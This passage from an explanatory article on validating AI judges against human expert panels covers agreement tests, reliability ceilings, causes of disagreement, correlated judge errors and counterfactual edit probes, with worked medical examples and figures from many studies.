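A judge that passes the test can stand in for one more rater from the same pool, with a loss in quality that the developer has accepted to save money. It may still miss the replies that matter most. Suppose three pharmacists all pass 70 of 100 replies and all fail 15 as dangerous. On each of the remaining 15, one pharmacist fails the reply and the other two pass it, and each pharmacist is the dissenter five times. A judge that passes every reply without reading it does better than each pharmacist on five replies, worse on 15 and equally well on 80. It therefore does at least as well as each pharmacist on 85% of replies, while each pharmacist does at least as well as the judge on 95%, or 75% after the allowance. With 100 replies, this difference is large enough for the judge to beat all three pharmacists, even though it passed every reply that they unanimously called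 dangerous.

Calderon and colleagues found something similar in SummEval's ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model also gave mostly top scores and passed the test, even though its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives rare verdicts more weight, which a developer of a safety judge would need.

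*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more grammatical than the other. The models matched the majority of a separate group of people on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs, while a single person found 47%.

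The test also gives a judge no credit for being right when the panel is wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts such as pass or fail, a judge achieves the best possible score by always giving the panel's majority verdict. An evaluation simulator trained on pharmacists would always give that verdict.

#### Panels with changing members

The original test requires the same people to rate all the cases, or at least a large shared set. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each case, replaces one with the judge's, and measures disagreement before and after. The judge passes if it is clear that the replacement raises disagreement by less than a tenth. About 100 cases were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best instructions.

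One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, has established labels as well as human ratings, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the judges that passed were accurate. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right. But in simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement among people fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

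### The reliability ceiling

Noise in the experts' ratings limits how well any judge can match them. Suppose a panel's scores have a reliability of 0.5, so half of their variation comes from consistent differences between replies and half from random error. A perfect judge follows the consistent half and can't predict the rest. Its highest possible correlation with the panel is:

ceiling = √reliability

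The highest correlation a judge can reach with this panel is √0.5, or about 0.71. A developer who saw a correlation of 0.65 might reject the judge as mediocre, even though 0.65 is close to that maximum.

Averaging more experts' scores raises the ceiling because their random errors partly cancel out. If one expert's scores have reliability r, the average of n experts' scores has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). The table gives the resulting ceilings.

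| Reliability of one expert | One expert | Average of three | Average of five | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows that an AI judge can agree more with a panel's majority verdict than with any of its members. Four people rated 168 images, and the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with their majority verdict.

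Dividing a correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without the experts' noise. If both sets of scores are noisy, we divide by the product of their ceilings. In one of the German counselling collections, the average of four experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with a separate set of single expert ratings. Correcting for the noise in both raised the correlation to about 0.86, so the two sets were mostly measuring the same thing.

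A judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other. If each expert has a reliability of 0.5, two experts correlate at 0.5 with each other, but a perfect judge would correlate at 0.71 with either of them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three trained experts on 1,994 answers. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.80. The study called judges near that level "human-like" and four that exceeded it "super-consistent", the highest of which had a kappa of 0.813. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a perfect judge would have reached about 0.89, so even these four had room to improve.

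### Scientific laws and human rights

Two studies from 2026 used expert panels, with very different results. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to assess formulas that models had proposed to explain scientific data. Five experts labelled 135 items for each of three tasks, and the researchers compared the AI judges' verdicts with the experts' majority verdicts.

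| Task | Judge's kappa with the majority | Kappa between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula scientifically valid? | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| How much of a hidden formula did the model recover? | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Did the model reproduce a published formula from memory? | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |

All three results fall within the experts' range, though the first is at the bottom of it. The comparison also favours the judges, because a majority of five is less noisy than the single experts in the last column. Still, the experts agreed well enough to provide a usable standard, and the judges came close to it. The tasks probably helped, because the judge of validity had a fixed list of requirements and could run code to check them, and the other two judges compared one formula with another.

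In a study with a harder task, Raina and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to reason about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was from 1 to 5, with the Court's own assessment for reference. Three AI judges did the same. The AI judges agreed with one another more (alpha of 0.41) than the students did (0.09). Each AI judge's correlation with the students' average was between 0.16 and 0.33.

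Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not valid substitutes for people. The figures can't establish that the judges lacked validity, because the students agreed too little with one another. If 0.09 is taken as one student's reliability, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, and a judge's expected correlation with that average can be at most about 0.48. Corrected for this limit, the judges' correlations would range from 0.33 to 0.69, which could describe a poor judge or a fairly good one.

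The researchers attribute the low alpha to ratings that bunched near the top of the scale. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but that is easy when nearly every response earns a 4 or a 5. Still, all three students and the judges ranked the three sets of instructions given to GPT-5.4 in the same order, so their averages contained some information that individual ratings did not. A panel that also rated some clearly bad reasoning would have tested the judges better.

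*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy study, describes the same difficulty. Kappa among people was 0.17 on 90 items, while kappa between two leading models was about 0.60. Reporting only the agreement between models would have made the judge look trustworthy. The study recommends measuring agreement among people first, and scoring judges against them only once that agreement is high enough.

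At the other extreme, the nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.97. When an AI judge disagrees with a panel this consistent, random error in the human ratings is unlikely to be the reason. Either the judge is wrong or all nine raters are, and the developer has to read the disputed cases to find out which.

### What experts have in common

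The ceiling formula treats everything that experts agree on as signal, including shared mistakes such as the paediatricians' old advice about peanuts. Recruiting more experts would average out their random errors but would not correct a shared mistake. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models is a problem for every test based on human ratings. Such a bias is likely in medicine, where models learn from the same textbooks and guidelines as the experts. Experts from other professions or countries may not share a particular mistake, but if the whole field shares it, only evidence other than expert judgment could expose it.

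Experts can also disagree for reasons that averaging doesn't remove. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business specialists spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to questions about executive decisions. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. Rankings based on the same specialist's preferences, general scores and checklist results correlated at 0.67 to 0.77, while rankings by different specialists correlated at only 0.34 to 0.43. Random slips alone would not easily produce this pattern. Each specialist seems to have had a fairly stable view of what made a good answer, and the views differed.

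In such cases there may be no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that rating criteria often have several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one rating reasonable. Forcing each rater to choose one and then taking the majority hides this, and a judge that gave another reasonable rating would score lower.

Moral questions add the problem of deciding who counts as an expert. An oncologist knows a patient's odds of survival better than most people do, but has no comparable authority on how bluntly a chatbot should state them. A panel of oncologists might agree that the chatbot should give the odds at once, while a panel of former patients might prefer that it first ask whether the person wants to know. Both panels could be highly reliable, yet a judge that matched one would fail when tested against the other.

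## What can be learned where judge and people disagree?

Agreement rates count every mismatch the same, whether it comes from a mistake or from a difference in values like the one between the oncologists and the former patients. Suppose a judge and an annotator give the same verdict on 900 of 1,000 medical replies. The other 100 might all be dangerous replies that the judge passed, or all dangerous replies that the annotator passed. The agreement rate would be 90% either way. The 900 matches do little to show which is true, so the developer has to find out why the two differed on the other 100.

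### Five causes of disagreement

The judge may be wrong. It passes the ibuprofen reply because the reply is clear and polite, while an annotator who knows about the bleeding risk fails it. The error can also be human, as when the hurried annotator passes the reply and the judge fails it. To find out which was wrong, the developer can send the reply to a fresh reviewer, such as a pharmacist with a table of interactions, without revealing which verdict came from the judge. The reviewer should also get some replies on which judge and annotator agreed. Otherwise the reviewer will know that every reply is disputed and may look for faults that aren't there.

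Sometimes the judge and the annotator disagree because neither has enough information to know the right answer. A full daily dose of paracetamol is safe for most adults but risky for someone with severe liver disease. If a patient asks about the dose without mentioning their liver, the judge may assume they are healthy while the annotator assumes they have severe liver disease. The developer can add the missing fact and ask both to grade the reply again. If their verdicts now match, the missing fact probably caused the disagreement.

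People who know all the facts can still disagree because a criterion is unclear. If the instructions ask whether a reply is "safe", one rater might take that to mean that it contains no dangerous advice, and another that it includes every warning the patient needs. The developer should reword the criterion without changing the reply or the facts, and see whether the disagreement goes away.

A real difference in values persists when both sides have the same facts and read the criterion in the same way. People should give the same verdicts if they grade the replies again later, and their verdicts may vary with a trait such as whether they have been seriously ill. Comparing groups of raters can reveal such a pattern, but a gap between groups can have other causes. For example, former patients may know something about hearing a prognosis that oncologists don't, and sharing it could close the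 gap.

Rewording can also conceal a difference in values. If the developer writes that the chatbot must give the odds of survival at once, the raters will probably start to agree, but only because the developer has chosen a side for them.

### A hundred disagreements

Suppose the developer investigates all 100 disagreements and finds these causes.

| Cause | Disagreements | Whose verdict was right? |
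|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 30 | The annotator's |
| Human error | 40 | The judge's |
| Unclear criterion | 15 | Depends on the wording |
| Difference in values | 10 | Depends on whose values set the standard |
| Missing information | 5 | Depends on the missing facts |

The original comparison counted all 100 disagreements as judge errors, which gave the judge an accuracy of 90%. Counting the judge as right in the 40 cases where the annotator erred raises this to 94%. The last 30 cases in the table have no settled answer yet, and the judge's accuracy would be 97% if all of them were settled in its favor. If the developer leaves them out, the judge is slightly more accurate than the annotator, with 940 of 970 replies right (96.9%) compared with 930 (95.9%).

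These figures assume that the judge and the annotator were right whenever they agreed. But both can miss the same drug interaction, and a review of disagreements would never find it. Suppose the pharmacist also reviews 100 of the 900 matching replies, chosen at random, and finds three that both got wrong. That suggests about 27 shared mistakes in the 900, which would lower the judge's accuracy to about 94%. With only three cases, this estimate is rough. The true rate of shared mistakes could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the judge's accuracy between 89% and 96%.

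As judges improve, more of the disagreements will be the annotator's fault. For pass-or-fail verdicts with independent mistakes, the judge's share is:

share caused by judge error = j(1 − h) / [j(1 − h) + h(1 − j)]

If a human annotator is wrong 5% of the time, an AI judge that is wrong 20% of the time causes 83% of their disagreements. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time causes half of them, and one that is wrong 1% of the time causes only 16%. Treating every disagreement as a judge error is therefore a fair approximation for a weak judge but very misleading for a strong one.

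### When the reference answer is wrong

Physics offers good evidence about faulty reference answers, because experts can check a disputed answer by calculation. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. The models were answering questions, not judging, but their scores, like a judge's, depended on how well they matched human answers. For each apparent mistake, the physicists decided whether the model, the grading software or the benchmark was at fault.

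On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, the model was at fault in only 4 of the 152 cases reviewed. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In others, the reference answer was wrong or the question left out an assumption needed to solve it.

The physicists also repaired questions, which works like the test for missing information. In a condensed matter theory benchmark, they repaired 29 of 50 questions and dropped one. Repairs included correcting the reference answer, adding a missing condition and stating which convention to use. With the same grading method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% before the corrections and 87% after. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47% to 79%, but the corrected set kept only 116 of the 202 questions,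 so the two scores are harder to compare.

The review had weaknesses that a developer checking a judge should avoid. The physicists could see the model's answers, which might have influenced them. On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. If the model had matched a wrong reference answer, nobody would have noticed, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

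Even new questions from leading specialists can be ambiguous. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers allowed for the different conventions the models had used. If the answer key had accepted only one convention for each of these two, a model that solved every problem could have scored as low as 96%.

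### More than one reasonable rating

When a criterion allows several answers, correcting the reference label won't help. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares two ways of collecting ratings in such cases: forced choice, where each rater must pick one rating, and response sets, where each rater records every rating that could reasonably apply.

Suppose ten pharmacists grade a reply that gives correct advice but mentions a side effect only in passing. Four think it should pass, three think it should fail, and three find both verdicts reasonable. If those three are forced to choose and pick "pass", the reply passes 7 to 3. If they pick "fail", it fails 6 to 4. The label depends on which verdict they pick, so an AI judge could also rate both verdicts as reasonable and still choose the opposite one.

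The paper describes four ways of combining the ratings. The table applies them to this reply, assuming the three undecided pharmacists choose "pass" when forced.

| What raters record | How the developer combines it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | Majority verdict | Pass |
| One rating | Share choosing each verdict | Pass 70%, fail 30% |
| Every reasonable rating | All verdicts that at least half accept | Pass and fail |
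| Every reasonable rating | Share accepting each verdict | Pass 70%, fail 60% |

A developer can't work out the last two rows from the first two, because a forced vote of 7 to 3 could also come from ten pharmacists who were all certain. The paper proves that forced choices are enough only when the options cover every combination, for example by including a "maybe" that raters must choose when both verdicts are reasonable.

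When asked for both kinds of rating, AI judges resolved unclear cases in different ways. On the fluency of summaries, a judge that chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

Such differences can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. The study covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and looked at how well each judge would decide which outputs to block or estimate how common a fault was. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets. An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, with eight models, gives an example from detecting toxic comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on forced choices. On response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions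 were 30% less consistent with people's.

The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the original raters had given only forced choices. They assumed that some share of the people who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis with different shares. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until that share reached 20% to 30%. The 31% loss is therefore the largest under the assumptions they tried, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

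In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items and using them to adjust the rest worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item, so response sets need not be expensive. The developer must still decide what to do with cases that could go either way. If the rule is to block a reply whenever at least half of the pharmacists would accept failing it, the reply in the example would be blocked, even though most of them passed it.

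### Do judges and people find the same cases hard?

If judges and people struggled with the same replies, a developer could use disagreement among people to find the judge's likely mistakes. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this with SummEval's ratings of 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five online workers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 small AI judges do the same, then fitted a statistical model to each group's scores:

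log-odds of the next higher score = quality − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − threshold for that score

The model predicts the score each rater will give each summary. Cong and colleagues call a case hard if the average distance between the actual and predicted scores is large. Suppose the model predicts a 3 from a strict rater and a 4 from a lenient one. If the strict rater gives a 5 and the lenient one gives a 2, each score is two points from its prediction, so the case is hard even though the average score is still 3.5.

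The judges' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37 with people's, but the correlation for hardness was only 0.09. With only the larger judges and the three experts, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness. Judges had most trouble with consistency, where 75% of cases were hard for them and 51% were hard for people. Coherence cases were more often hard for people (57%) than for judges (35%).

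Checking consistency means comparing each claim with the source, which may be harder for a small model than for a careful reader. Coherence depends more on taste, so people may apply different standards while the judges apply similar ones. If so, the judges aren't more accurate on coherence just because they agree with each other more than people do.

Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because eight human scores measure a case's difficulty only roughly, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. But noise would not easily explain why consistency and coherence moved in opposite directions. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so different cases might be hard for leading models.

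The researchers also trained a simple classifier to find cases that were easy for people but hard for judges, using features such as the summary's length and how many digits it contained. Given one such case and one other case, it correctly identified which was which 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use a classifier like this to choose which cases people should check, but it would miss many of them.

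### Agreement for different reasons

Matching verdicts can also hide disagreement. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, studied whether AI judges and clinicians found the same gaps in medical answers. An answer counted as incomplete if it left out information a patient needed to make a safe decision. Three models acted as judges, with several sets of instructions.

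When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they cited the same main omission in 25% of cases, partly overlapping reasons in 45%, and entirely different reasons in 30%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's explanation instead listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

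If an AI judge and a clinician both fault an answer but point to different omissions, an agreement rate would count this as a success. But if a developer used the judge's comments to rewrite the answer, the new version would still lack the warning the clinician found missing. The judge may still be right, since both omissions may be real and clinicians don't list everything that could be added. Having another clinician review the judge's reasons would help to settle this.

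When the judge and the clinician reached different verdicts, their reasons helped identify the cause. If only the judge called an answer incomplete, the missing item was usually something the clinician considered inessential, which suggests that they had different standards for completeness. If only the clinician called it incomplete, the judge's reasons usually didn't mention the omission, which is more likely to be a judge error.

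These results depend partly on AI verdicts. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges under test, also compared the reasons, guided by a few examples that two of the researchers had labelled. On one of the two datasets, clinicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 decided which ones each answer met. The judges were also poor at the task. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, they would have ranked them correctly between 49% and 66% of the time, so some of their matches with clinicians were probably luck.

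### When several AI judges agree

A developer might ask several AI judges to settle disagreements instead of paying a pharmacist. If three judges were each wrong about 8% of replies and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together on only about 1 reply in 2,000. In practice, judges share many of their mistakes, so each extra vote adds less evidence. The value of a panel depends on ρ, the average correlation between its members' errors:

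effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to ten judges built from five small models and to a panel of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, made the same calculation.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
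|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The leading models were more accurate than the small ones, at 91% to 93% on RewardBench, but their errors were more strongly correlated. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google models. In SynthAVE, however, errors were less correlated between judges from different model families (0.34) than between judges from the same family (0.53).

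A panel can still be useful, since SynthAVE's was more accurate than any of its members. The majority verdict of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time on RewardBench, about one point above their average. But on a set of safety comparisons, the majority matched 68% of the labels, below the three models' average of 71%.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats every vote as independent with one that treats each item as a single observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

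Errors in the labels could explain some of the correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge makes independent mistakes on 4% of items. Each judge will appear 92% accurate, and any two will appear to have an error correlation of 0.46 and to share mistakes 6.5 times as often as expected by chance. These figures are close to those for the leading models, even though the imaginary judges have no weaknesses in common.

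Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random. This barely changed the correlation among the ten small judges, because those judges were wrong on more than a third of items. The same number of wrong labels could matter much more for judges that are rarely wrong.

When AI judges all disagree with a label, the developer has to look at the item to know whether the judges share a weakness or the label is wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges disagreed with the label on 51 items, about 5% of the total, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one. In about half of these verdicts, the judges saw a contradiction where the label recorded none. This could be a shared weakness or a different understanding of what counts as a contradiction. A person could recheck 51 items in an afternoon, and unanimous disagreement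 from AI judges is a good way to decide which labels to recheck first.

### Whose verdicts should count?

An overall agreement rate can hide large differences between groups of raters. Suppose 80% of a developer's raters come from one group and 20% from another, and each rater's verdict counts equally. A judge that agrees with the larger group 90% of the time and with the smaller one 40% of the time agrees with raters 80% of the time overall. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would make the 80% estimate more precise without revealing the gap. If the developer takes a majority vote on each reply, the smaller group's verdicts may disappear from the labels.

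In SummEval, how closely the AI judges agreed with people depended on which raters were counted. The larger judges in the study by Cong and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the quality estimates from all eight raters, and of 0.69 with those from the three experts alone. The other five raters, who were online workers, might have been less careful, or they might have valued different things in a summary. If they were careless, the developer should rely on the experts, but if they had different values, the experts' verdicts are the better standard only if the summaries are meant for readers like the experts.

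To find out which explanation is right, the developer can have both groups regrade some of the summaries, with the same facts and a clearer criterion. Careless raters will often contradict their earlier scores, while people with different values will mostly repeat them. The developer should choose which groups to compare in advance, because testing 20 groups that don't really differ will produce one false difference on average at the usual 5% significance level.

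Once the other causes have been ruled out, agreement statistics can't determine which group should set the standard. In deciding how bluntly the chatbot should give a prognosis, the developer could follow the majority of patients, give more weight to people who have been seriously ill, or require the chatbot to ask each patient what they want to know. Each choice could make a different judge the most accurate. A developer who chooses after seeing the results could pick whichever group the judge already agrees with, so the developer has to set the standard before testing the judge.

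## Do edited test cases show what a judge responds to?

If a judge gives the same verdicts as the people a developer chose as the standard, that doesn't show why it gave them. One way to find out is to change one feature of a reply and check whether the verdict changes as it should. The original and edited replies form a pair of test cases called a counterfactual probe. Because the developer makes the edit, the right verdict often doesn't depend on what an annotator noticed.

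### Changing the dose, then the tone

Suppose a healthy adult asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache, and a chatbot correctly answers that two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day is safe. To test an AI judge of medical safety, a developer changes "four" to "eight", which doubles the daily maximum to 8 grams, enough to damage the liver. The judge should pass the original reply and fail the edited one. The developer then restores the correct dose and changes only the tone, from warm to curt. The judge should pass this version too.

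Combining the two edits gives four versions of the reply. The table shows how three imaginary judges would grade them.

| Version | Judge that follows the dose | Judge that follows the tone | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, warm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Right dose, curt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Double dose, warm | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Double dose, curt | Fail | Fail | Pass |

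If every safe reply in a validation set were warm and every dangerous one curt, the first two judges would match the labels equally well, but they would judge the edited versions differently.

This probe may not distinguish Judge A from Judge B, because even a hurried annotator might notice "eight times a day". A better probe for that purpose keeps the reply unchanged and adds "I take warfarin" to a question about ibuprofen. This makes an acceptable reply dangerous, and only Judge A changes its verdict.

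Models can help make such edits in large numbers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserts errors into medical answers and has GPT-5.6 Luna check that each error is of the intended type and could plausibly change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians then review the results.

### Invariance and responsiveness

Given many edited pairs, a developer can estimate two probabilities, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* defines:

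S = probability that the verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the construct unchanged

R = probability that the verdict changes when an edit changes the construct

S is the judge's invariance, and R is its responsiveness, which the paper calls construct sensitivity. If a judge keeps its verdict after 46 of 50 edits to tone and changes it after 30 of 50 edits to dose, S is 0.92 and R is 0.60.

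An edit's size doesn't determine which probability it counts towards. Changing one digit of a dose can make a reply dangerous, while rewriting the whole reply in formal language may leave it just as safe. The criterion does matter, so for a judge of bedside manner, the change from warm to curt would count towards R.

A developer needs both S and R. A judge that passes everything never changes its verdict, so it has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict at every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, though neither is useful. The paper proves that any combination of S and R is possible, so a developer can't infer R from a high S. Tests that only add padding or change the formatting measure S alone, and the judge that passes everything would score perfectly on them.

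Mittal and Arike (2026) show in *C²-Faith* that a judge's responsiveness to edits can be misleading on its own. They replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems with a plausible but illogical step. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the broken steps and OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 92.0%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also flagged 29.6% of the original, sound steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini. If 100 of 1,000 steps were broken, DeepSeek-V3.1 would catch about three more broken steps than o4-mini and raise about 170 more false alarms.

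For judges that give scores, S and R also depend on the pass mark. If the pass mark is zero, every reply passes, so S is 1 and R is 0. Suppose one judge has an S of 0.80 and an R of 0.60 at its usual pass mark, and another has 0.95 and 0.45 at its own. The first looks more responsive, but irrelevant edits also sway it more easily. If the developer moved its pass mark until its S was also 0.95, its R might fall to 0.30, making it the worse judge. Judges can therefore be compared fairly on R only when they have the same S.

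### Seven judges and overstated claims

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* made this comparison for one construct, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A claim can do this by covering more cases or by being more certain than the evidence allows. If the evidence supports "this drug may reduce pain in adults over 65", the claim that it "may reduce pain in all adults" covers too many people, and the claim that it "reduces pain in adults over 65" is too certain.

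Models from one family wrote the edits, models from a second family checked that the facts had not changed, and the judges came from other families. Three people then independently labelled all 478 items. They saw the evidence and both versions of each sentence, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either version claimed too much. On average, two labellers agreed on 85% of items. The study kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

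An early version of the process shows why people made this decision. It let the checking model reject edits that it judged did not widen the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim firmer, and each time its output described the change but called it unimportant. A test built this way would have contained only changes that models already treat as important.

Each judge graded the sentences, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its S at 0.90 or higher. S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319.

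| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

The judges responded to the claims, changing 32% of their verdicts when the claim changed and under 6% when it didn't. But they missed about two thirds of the changes that people recognised. The judges are also only loosely matched on S, which ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. The two with the highest S have the lowest R, which may partly reflect where their cut-offs fell. Nemotron 3 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash have the same S, so the difference in their R is easier to trust.

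Some edits were much easier for the judges to notice than others.

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Covers more | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring subject | Covers more | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Commits harder | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general pattern | Covers more | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Covers more | 29.9% |
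| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Commits harder | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Commits harder | 21.0% |

The judges noticed 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that stated it more strongly. All seven judges noticed the first kind more often, though for Llama 4 Scout the gap was only 0.3 percentage points. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that deleted hedges and conditions would be hard to notice because a deletion leaves no trace in the sentence. The results don't fit this prediction well. Judges noticed a deleted condition more often than two of the edits that widened a claim, and they noticed an added intensifier almost as rarely as a deleted hedge. The researchers also report another grouping of the seven edits that explains the differences slightly better.

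The figure for S doesn't cover length, one of the best-known biases of AI judges. The study tried two kinds of edit meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but excluded both because the annotators agreed on them too rarely. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something the evidence didn't. Also, only one of the three annotators thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. The remaining edits changed only formatting, formality or the order of clauses, so S could be lower for a wider range of irrelevant changes.

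The results cover only one construct, in English. The study describes four domains but doesn't report results for each, so the pattern might not hold in all of them. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models. The abstract reports that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but the researchers had not run the experiment to test this.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

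A judge should detect a completely reversed answer more easily than a missing "may". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 medical conversations from HealthBench. For each conversation, a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response meant to meet a particular criterion and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, judged both.

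The judge reversed its verdict correctly in 186 of the 493 usable pairs (37.7%). In 88 pairs (17.8%) it reversed the wrong way, passing the response meant to fail and failing the one meant to pass. In the other 219 (44.4%) it gave both responses the same verdict. The paper's text gives this last figure as 39.6%, which doesn't match its counts.

The counts imply that the judge assessed about 60% of individual responses correctly. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with that accuracy would get both members of a pair right about 36% of the time, close to the observed 37.7%. The judge's R is higher, at 0.556, because R counts changes in either direction. A developer should therefore count changes in the right direction separately.

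Some of the failures may come from the test pairs rather than the judge, because Mistral-7B may have written responses that did not meet or violate the criterion as intended. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but do not give an error rate. The two responses in each pair also differed in more than the criterion, since the model wrote each one from scratch.

A second experiment kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8% of responses from Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those from Meta's Llama. These figures look worse than the first result, but they are harder to interpret because the judge said that the response met neither criterion in 82% of the Gemma cases and 65% of the Llama cases, which can be correct. For example, if one criterion requires a reply to say that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and the other requires it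 to say that the combination is safe, a reply that never mentions warfarin fails both. The verdict has to reverse only when the criteria are exact opposites, such as "mentions the risk" and "does not mention the risk".

Developers can also test S by editing the instructions without changing their meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on scoring scales but kept the description of each level. It concludes from 35 combinations of judge and test set that the numbers themselves influence scores.

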